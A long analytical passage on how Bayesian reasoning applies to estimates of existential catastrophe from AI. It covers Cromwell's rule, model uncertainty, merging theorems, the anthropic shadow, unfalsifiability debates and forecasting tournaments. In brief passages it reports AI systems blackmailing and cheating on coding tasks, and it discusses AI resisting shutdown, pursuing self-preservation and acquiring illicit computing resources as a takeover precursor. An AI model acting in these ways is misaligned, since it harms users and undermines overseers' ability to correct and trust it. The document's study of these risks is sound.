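Easwaran has a reply to each argument for regularity. We can follow Karl Popper and treat P(A | B) as a basic quantity that exists even when P(B) is 0, instead of defining it by division. A person can then learn something they had given a probability of 0, and this can raise another claim from 0 to a high probability. Skyrms's seller doesn't have to consider $0 a fair price. Selling at that price has an expected gain of 0, the same as not selling, but the seller can refuse because a loss is possible and a gain isn't.

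Easwaran argues more generally that a person's beliefs include which outcomes they consider possible, as well as how probable each one is. Two claims can therefore both have a probability of 0 even though one is possible and the other isn't. Philosophers haven't settled how to rank such claims. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong, 2023) gives a counterexample to the rankings proposed by de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran.

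A possible event can have probability 0, such as a dart landing exactly on a given line, but this hardly affects forecasts about AI. "Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100" covers an enormous range of futures, so it is more like a region of the dartboard than a line. A forecaster who gives 5% to a catastrophe in the 2060s can still give 0 to one that begins at a single exact instant. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that endless coin tosses and perfectly continuous spinners don't arise in scientific practice, although he thinks other cases of the problem do.

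Easwaran's reply to the stubbornness argument doesn't help someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0. On his account, they can change their mind only after learning something else they had given a probability of 0. But the evidence about AI consists of things like test results, security incidents and research papers, which nobody should give a probability of 0 in advance. The proof therefore still applies, and such evidence can't move this person from 0.

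Regularity only forbids giving probability 0 to something you consider possible, so someone who is sincerely certain that AI could never cause a catastrophe doesn't violate it. To criticise them, we have to ask whether anyone could have good enough reasons to be that certain.

### Model uncertainty

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that almost nobody does. Their subject is scientific reports that give tiny probabilities to enormous disasters. Such a report gives the probability of the disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound, and no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself mistaken. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is:

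P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the report puts the disaster at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, they still think the disaster unlikely, and give that one in a thousand as well. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Even if the report's figure had been zero, the reader's probability would still be one in a million.

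One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying mistakes. Experts also make serious mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954, American weapons designers expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

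The best comparison for AI may be the safety case for particle colliders. Before a collider called RHIC opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times their limit on the risk.

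The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived cosmic rays, but anyone able to make that argument must live on a planet that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The formula includes P(X | not-A) because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

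According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone could hold that as an overall credence only if they thought the chance of a mistake in the reasoning, multiplied by the chance of disaster given such a mistake, was also below 10⁻⁴⁰.

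If an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the probability. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate very close to 1. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed argument can overestimate the risk when its estimate is in the middle of the range.

They also consider that their own argument may be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that readers should simply accept the report's one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the overall probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. This is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

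### Near-certain positions on AI

Few people who discuss AI risk put their p(doom) at exactly 0 or 1, but some come close.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century at 99.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2 October 2026). Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026) reports that he gave this figure on Lex Fridman's podcast and argued that no AI system used so far has been completely reliable, so he doubts that anyone can fully rule out catastrophic failures in more advanced ones.

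Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is at the other end. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes his probability as "effectively zero". Origo lists him and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, among the experts who firmly reject predictions of an AI apocalypse.

Neither 99.9% nor "effectively zero" breaks Cromwell's rule, but model uncertainty is a problem for both. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument about AI should return to what they would have believed without that argument, rather than adopt the opposite conclusion. For illustration, the table uses 5%, the risk of extinction from AI that Origo reports from a survey of more than 2,700 AI specialists.

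| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall probability if the argument implies 99.9% | Overall probability if the argument implies 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 0.5% |

If Yampolskiy means 99.9% as his overall credence, and would believe 5% without his argument, he can allow at most about one chance in 950 that the argument is flawed. That is too confident, because showing that every AI system sometimes fails doesn't show that one of the failures will kill everybody, or that people will go on building more powerful systems for a century without learning to contain them. Field quotes Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% rather than 99.9%, a tenfold difference in the odds.

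A sceptic can object that 5% is too high. If they would put the risk at only 0.1% without their argument, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed still leaves a risk of one in 100,000. That is 50 times the one in five million that Thorstad once gave for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

The sceptic can also offer several arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. The best safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they didn't evaporate, they would keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that did visible damage. The third was that if they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

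If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that the common arguments about AI aren't so independent. Respondents who thought people overstate the catastrophic risks also tended to believe that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. If advanced systems did develop goals and resist being switched off, these reassurances would fail together. Pessimists have the same problem, because their beliefs also tended to occur together in the survey.

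Field also found that 63% of the respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. People who already worry may read more about the subject, and only about 10% of those Field contacted replied. Still, someone who has never encountered the main argument for a danger has a poor basis for giving it a probability near 0.

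Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* notes that Yudkowsky refuses to soften this into a percentage. The claim is conditional on somebody building superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who is 99% sure of the claim, but sees only a 50% chance that anyone will build such an AI, has an overall probability of about 50% that everyone dies this way. The 99% is also subject to model uncertainty, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. If that chance is 10%, and the reader would give a 5% probability to everyone dying once such an AI exists even if the argument is flawed, the 99% falls to about 90% and the overall probability to about 45%.

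Doubt about the reasoning behind a moderate estimate hardly changes it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the same event above 10%, and objects that such numbers sound scientific without any data behind them. But if a reader thinks there is an even chance that the reasoning behind the 10% is worthless, and would believe 1% without it, their overall probability is 5.5%, which is the same order of magnitude as 10%.

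### Very small numbers

Cromwell's rule excludes only probabilities of 0 and 1. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a trillion follows the rule, as does someone who puts it at 40%, and evidence could still change their mind. Twelve independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, would bring them from one in a trillion to even odds.

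Tiny probabilities can also be well founded. Ord and colleagues repeat Yudkowsky's remark that running a lottery requires people to correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. Lottery organisers know exactly how the draw works and can check the results of many draws. Nobody has comparable knowledge or repeated trials for the next century of AI.

A probability isn't a reason to worry just because it is above 0. The rule against assigning 0 applies even to a potato becoming president, yet nobody should prepare for that. AI risk can't be ruled out either, but Carlsmith thinks it is very different from the potato and worth debating in rough numbers. He is right only because there are serious arguments that AI could be dangerous.

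Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry about their own method, which might seem to rule out every action because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that when there is no plausible way for an action to cause the disaster, not doing it seems just as likely to cause it, so the two chances cancel out. A sceptic who wants to treat AI like the pencil therefore has to show that the proposed routes to catastrophe are implausible.

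Someone whose argument leads them to put the risk at one in a trillion must be extraordinarily sure that the argument is sound. If they would otherwise believe 5%, the chance that the argument is flawed must be below one in 50 billion. We can be that confident that a potato won't become US president without a perfect argument, because even if we are wrong about American election law, a potato can't take the oath.

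## When evidence cannot separate the hypotheses

Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that two people who start far apart should end up with similar probabilities if they see the same evidence and update correctly. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. One person gives the biased coin a probability of 1%, and another gives it 99%. They toss it 100 times and get 70 heads, which is about 3,700 times as probable if the coin is biased as if it is fair. The first person's probability rises to 97.4% and the second's to 99.9997%.

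People who disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe have been watching the same events for years, and their estimates still differ by orders of magnitude. Some of them may be updating badly, but even correct updating brings their estimates closer only if the evidence is more probable on one view than on the other.

### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of the coin result in 1962. According to Parmigiani's (2012) summary in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, all rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they get enough common data. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement between the two people on what events are possible.

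QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact statement. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless stream of observations. Suppose that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Then the person with probabilities Q should be certain that their predictions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their predictions, across all future events, shrinks towards zero. If the condition also holds with P and Q swapped, both people should be certain of this.

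The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one person is sure a coin is fair and another is sure it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, but the first gives probability 0 to the long-run share of heads being 60%, and the second gives it probability 1. However many tosses they watch, the first will give the next toss a 50% chance of heads and the second will give it 60%.

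People can also agree about the near future without agreeing about the distant future. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that predictions of near-future events can converge in many cases where Blackwell and Dubins's condition fails. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely gives probability 0 to the coin being exactly fair. If it is fair, their forecast for the next toss still approaches 50%, though they will never believe that the long-run share of heads is exactly half. Similarly, two people might come to agree about next year's AI models but still disagree about 2100.

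The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. Two people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone by 2100 may keep disagreeing until 2100 has passed without extinction. That would be consistent with the theorem, but the agreement would come too late to help anyone decide what to do before then.

### Survival and the timing of the danger

Each year without a catastrophe is evidence against some kinds of danger but not others. If AI carried a constant 5% annual risk of catastrophe, the probability of a year without one would be 95%, compared with 100% if AI were safe. The likelihood ratio for constant danger against safety is therefore 0.95 after one such year, 0.60 after ten and 0.21 after thirty.

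But suppose AI is harmless until somebody builds a system more capable than all of humanity, and very dangerous afterwards. Until then, survival is certain on this hypothesis too, so the likelihood ratio between late danger and safety stays at 1 however many years go by. In the table, the three hypotheses start with equal probabilities, and nobody builds such a system during the years shown.

| Years without a catastrophe | AI is safe | Constant 5% yearly risk | Danger only from systems not yet built |
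|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 38.5% | 23.0% | 38.5% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 9.7% | 45.2% |
| 100 | 49.9% | 0.3% | 49.9% |

The years without a catastrophe almost rule out the constant-risk hypothesis, but they make the late-danger hypothesis more probable, because it gains half the probability that the constant-risk hypothesis loses. So a pessimist who expects late danger is right not to be reassured by survival alone.

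The passage of time can still provide indirect evidence against late danger. If a pessimist was confident that someone would build such a system by 2040, and nobody has by 2060, their timetable was wrong and the risk by 2100 is probably lower. Other evidence, such as how models behave after training, may also distinguish late danger from safety.

### The anthropic shadow

Another reason survival seems to be poor evidence is that nobody could have observed anything else. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we therefore underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented our existence. The shadow is the part of possible history that no living observer could find in their past.

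In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the 500 that had one. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

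This gap is larger for deadlier disasters. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the historical record. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* applies the same reasoning to our ancestors, who survived at least five mass extinctions, and concludes that "past success is no evidence for future success".

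Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the count of planets but rejects the conclusion. The survivors have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate implies, but their survival is evidence that the rate is low. He shows that these two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose people know that an eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on their planet, but don't know whether the chance of an eruption in each million years is 50% or 10%. They have survived ten of these million-year periods, and the planet's rocks show one eruption in that time.

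| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 50% | Probability if the rate is 10% | Rate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival through all ten periods | 0.25% | 38.9% | 10%, by 154 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% | 50%, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.098% | 3.87% | 10%, by 40 to 1 |

Someone who tossed a coin ten times and saw one head would also favour a 10% chance of heads over a 50% chance by 40 to 1. How deadly the eruptions are makes no difference, because given one eruption, the chance that it was harmless is 10% whatever the eruption rate. Thomas says people who correct for the shadow use the middle row of this calculation and forget the top one.

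Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a planet whose inhabitants face no risk of extinction. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so the shadow doesn't affect her, and she can treat the eruptions like coin tosses. A person on Earth has the same geological records and knows the same facts about both planets. The only difference is that one knows "I am the Martian" and the other knows "I am the Earthling", and Thomas can't see how that could bear on how often volcanoes erupt.

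*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar case with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. Players who plan to keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while players who plan to switch survive both about one time in 1,000. So you have good reason to keep your gun. You would have no such reason if your survival weren't evidence about which gun you picked, on the grounds that you couldn't have observed your own death.

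The dispute isn't completely settled. Thomas assumes that in ordinary situations we should match our credences to known chances, without considering what someone who doesn't yet know who they are should believe. Philosophers disagree about that. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which describes itself as extremely uncertain, finds that there is still an anthropic shadow if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. But there is no obvious reason to choose that comparison, and the roulette example is a strong reason to count survival as evidence.

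If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need to correct the collider safety argument for relying on our survival. Their method implied that events that would destroy our cosmic neighbourhood are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas's simpler calculation, which uses only the 13.7 billion years without such an event, gives at least 4.5 billion years.

Similarly, he thinks that 200,000 years of human survival favour a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million per year over a risk of 7 in 100,000 per year by about a million to one. This is strong evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people all along, but hardly any evidence about AI systems that nobody has built. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the risks humans create, but they apply their correction mainly to natural hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from records on Earth. Whichever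 side is right about the shadow, past survival is weak evidence about the risk from AI if the danger starts late.

### Probabilities that depend on the framework

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, turns this problem into a general argument. The essay calls a probability canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid hitting Earth is canonical, because astronomers agree on how asteroids move and every new observation narrows the estimate. The essay doesn't object to Bayesian reasoning, but argues that even people with unlimited computing power couldn't agree on a probability of AI catastrophe.

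The essay illustrates this with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die anyway if we do nothing. Yudkowsky answered with a parable that compared AI to an approaching asteroid. (Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a particular risk, and he works through values from 1% to 99%.)

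In this argument, each outlook works like a programming language that makes some futures easy to describe and others hard. Solomonoff's method favours short descriptions, so someone whose language describes disaster briefly will start with a higher probability of disaster than someone whose language needs a longer description. If the evidence fits both outlooks equally well, that difference never goes away.

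Suppose one group of models puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% and another group puts it at 1%. One person's language favours the high-risk group by ten bits, or about 1,000 to 1, and another's favours the low-risk group by the same amount. If the evidence can shift these odds by at most a factor of 2, the first person's probability of catastrophe will stay above 89% and the second's below 2%. If each language favoured its group by only one bit, and the evidence did not shift the odds, their probabilities would be 60% and 31%.

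This follows from the essay's main theorem, but the theorem assumes the most disputed point, that the evidence can barely change the odds between the competing models. The essay calls this condition "evidential screening" and doesn't show that the evidence about AI meets it. Its later claim that screening "proves" that data can't wash out the priors only restates the assumption.

The large gap also requires the two languages to disagree by many bits about which futures are simple. This disagreement can't exceed the length of a program that translates between the languages, but it has no guaranteed minimum, so two very different languages could make the same futures simple. The author admits that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's frameworks aren't formal languages, so nobody can measure the difference between them.

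Another theorem in the essay concerns how the catastrophe is defined. "Permanent loss of humanity's potential" means that after some date humanity never recovers. A computer program that sorts simulated futures into "lost" and "not lost" has to stop after a finite time, so it will misclassify some futures in which recovery comes later. This is a problem for anyone who wants an exact definition of permanent disempowerment, but it doesn't affect the claim "AI will kill every human by 2100", which a simulation can settle by running to 2100.

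A commenter on the essay disputed the assumption of screening, pointing out that aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still use physics to predict what a moon-sized meteor would do to their planet. Arguments about AI likewise depend on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday experience contains a great deal of evidence about those. An ideal reasoner with enough patience could use that evidence to overwhelm any prior.

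The author replied that the aliens already know the relevant mechanism, while people who argue about AI disagree about what it is. If "AI will deceive us" and "institutions will keep AI safe" predict everything we see today equally well, their likelihood ratio is 1, and more computing power can't supply the missing evidence.

The commenter has the stronger argument, because the reply holds only if the competing theories predict everything equally well. Real theories about how training shapes goals, or how governments respond to accidents, don't do that. Weak evidence also adds up: thirty independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together change the odds by a factor of 237. But facts about one industry are far from independent, and people are much worse than the commenter's ideal reasoner at extracting evidence from them. The essay may therefore be wrong about what the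 evidence could show and still be a fair description of why people haven't agreed.

### One event, read in opposite directions

People with rival views can also disagree about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower the probability of existential catastrophe. The essay gives the example of a hypothetical new AI model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook may take this as a sign that AI's abilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while someone with Bostrom's may see a warning that will push governments to act in time.

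If both people start at 20%, and the first gives the event a likelihood ratio of 2 while the second gives it 0.5, they end up at 33% and 11%. Both updates are consistent with Bayes' theorem. Their p(doom) now differs because they already disagreed about how AI and governments behave, and so interpreted the new model differently.

The author models a long series of such events as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows the gap between two people's views by one step. If the gap is ten steps wide and every observation narrows it, they will agree after ten observations. If 40% of observations widen it, they will need 50 on average, and if 49% do, they will need 500. If more than half widen it, they may never agree.

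This model describes how people could disagree, but doesn't prove that they will behave this way. Over unlimited time, it also conflicts with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which implies that two people who agree on what is possible must each be certain that their predictions will eventually merge, so the gap can't keep growing forever. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that strictly permanent polarisation involves people who give probability 0 to each other's explanations. But the gap between people who meet the theorem's condition could easily grow for a few decades, which is long enough to matter.

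### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Critics may say a theory isn't science if it fits whatever happens. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims in the long term to automate all valuable work.

Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. But they think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about what present training methods do should make testable predictions about present systems. They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, then insisted that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

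Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be either generous or planning to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

In this example, the cookies hardly change the odds, since a poisoner would bring them too. We dismiss the poisoning theory because its prior is tiny. Many people bring food to work, and almost none of them are murderers. Nobody has a similar record of superintelligent AIs, so we can't infer from the comparison that the prior for hostile AI should be equally small.

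Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence six kinds of misbehaviour by real systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and antisemitic statements by Grok. They say we should expect these if training gives AI alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviour, and that the list therefore supports human-like drives instead.

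In the comments on a forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one reader called the book's evidence weak but meaningful. Another argued that if AI systems are dangerous because they resemble bad people, that is a different argument from the book's. The second reader is right, but the distinction doesn't make AI safe. Evidence that AI has human-like motives lowers the probability that its motives are alien, and may lower the probability of catastrophe much less, because a very powerful AI with the motives of a human blackmailer could also be dangerous.

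Another reply to Barnett and colleagues was that they are wrong to insist that only empirical evidence counts. Theory can change a credence, as it does for asteroid impacts larger than any we have observed. But the physics behind those calculations has passed many other tests, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for that kind of support.

"Unfalsifiable" can mean that no observation could ever contradict a claim, or that no evidence available now can change its probability. A claim can have either property without the other. No finite number of tosses can contradict "this coin lands heads 70% of the time", but 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would make it extremely improbable. Opening an envelope sealed until 2100 could refute a claim about its contents, even if no evidence available before then can change the claim's probability.

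"If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die" is falsifiable in the first sense, because a single survivor would refute it. But the test comes late and could be fatal. Before then, observations can change the claim's probability only through the theories behind it, such as the theory that training produces alien goals. To use observations this way, defenders of such a theory must say how probable various observations would be if it were true.

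Bayes' theorem already penalises theories that fit everything. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A vague theory gives each 10%, while a precise one gives 90% to a single outcome and divides the rest equally. The odds shift by a factor of nine towards the precise theory if its predicted outcome occurs, and by the same factor towards the vague theory if any other outcome occurs. A theory that allows any outcome cannot be refuted, but it gains little support when events go as its supporters hoped.

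Barnett and colleagues can fairly ask what Yudkowsky and Soares would have said if none of the six kinds of misbehaviour had occurred. If they would have been just as worried, the misbehaviour shouldn't have made them more worried. Optimists face the same question. Barnett and colleagues expect people to make AI safe by finding and fixing problems in successive versions, and point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this trial and error can't continue once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because the safety methods then have to work the first time.

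Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp divide. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. If AI passes through a similar stage, people will see systems that can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Both sides could predict what will happen during that stage.

### Agreeing on precursors in advance

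*Unprecedented Catastrophes* similarly proposes that opponents look for an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and agree in advance how they would change their minds if they saw it. Public health experts might agree, for example, that a novel pandemic must follow sustained transmission between people. For AI, the paper's example is a system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Forecasting researchers use the word "crux" for a question whose answer would change someone's mind, and have run experiments to look for cruxes.

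Suppose a sceptic at 1% and a pessimist at 60% agree that such an acquisition has a 40% chance of happening by 2030 if AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 4% chance if it won't. Both should multiply their odds of catastrophe by 10 if the acquisition happens by 2030, and by 60 ÷ 96, or 0.625, if it doesn't.

| | Before | If the acquisition happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
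| Sceptic | 1% | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| Pessimist | 60% | 93.8% | 48.4% |

The pessimist and the sceptic now move in the same direction, but they aren't much closer to agreement. The pessimist's odds are about 150 times the sceptic's both before and after the test, because both multiplied their odds by the same likelihood ratio. People who agree about likelihood ratios converge only when enough evidence pushes all their probabilities towards 0 or all of them towards 1. It would take three independent precursors, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, to bring both above 90%, or six independent absences to bring both below 10%.

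It also isn't enough to agree that an event must come before a catastrophe. The sceptic and the pessimist might both accept that an AI would need to acquire computing power before taking over, but the sceptic might think that many harmless AIs would acquire it too. The pessimist would then see the event as strong evidence of a coming takeover, and the sceptic would see it as weak evidence. They also need to agree on the timing. If the acquisition could come just a day before the catastrophe, a decade without one wouldn't reassure either of them, and seeing it would leave no time to act.

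## What forecasting studies have measured

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Philip Tetlock, has asked AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, debate it, and look for events that would change their minds. Nobody will know for decades whose estimates were better, but the studies measured how much informed people disagree and how much debate changes their estimates. By mid-2025 enough short-term questions had resolved to compare the two groups' accuracy on them.

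### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts, including 32 in AI, and the rest were superforecasters. They first made forecasts privately, then discussed them online for months. The organisers paid cash prizes to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful.

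By the end, the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider this the best exercise of its kind, stress the spread within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The two groups were proportionally closer on the chance of a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, which the experts put at 20% and the superforecasters at 9%.

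The gap between the two groups shrank more in percentage points than as a ratio. In the private forecasts at the start, the AI experts gave extinction from AI a probability of 6% and the superforecasters gave it 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The difference fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. The ratio matters more to a Bayesian, because a superforecaster at 0.38% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach 3%.

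In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, calls the persuasion "largely a wash" and says that news during the tournament may have caused some of the movement. He remembers an expert basing a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Some participants later blamed tiredness and the comment threads, which they found a poor place to settle complicated disagreements.

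Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but not if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when the outcome can't embarrass them. They support this by reporting that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

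That pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects danger only from systems that nobody has built yet would also make ordinary forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for 2100. The same people also predicted that other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be higher than they were. This error is stronger evidence because the tournament could check it.

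### How the answer format changes small probabilities

The institute also put its questions to several hundred members of the public. Their median probability was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then showed people from the same group examples of known probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a one in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become a US president. They asked for the estimates again, this time asking people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million.

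No one could justify such a change by conditionalising, because it would take evidence 600,000 times as probable in a world without catastrophe as in a world with one. The death rate from lightning is far weaker evidence than that. Most of these people probably had no settled credence. When asked for a percentage, they chose one that felt small as percentages go, and the examples changed their idea of what counts as small.

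The lower figure isn't obviously better, because the examples may have led people to answer too low. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. The second survey changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show how much each contributed.

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on both groups, because the experts already had opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that a much smaller one would still matter. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by a factor of only 100, the estimate would fall to about one in 26,000.

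### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Online debate between large teams might be a bad way to change minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

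The participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments were not the reason.

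The researchers found moderate evidence that the two sides had engaged with each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 or 100 did not. However, a commenter under the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its opening claim, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

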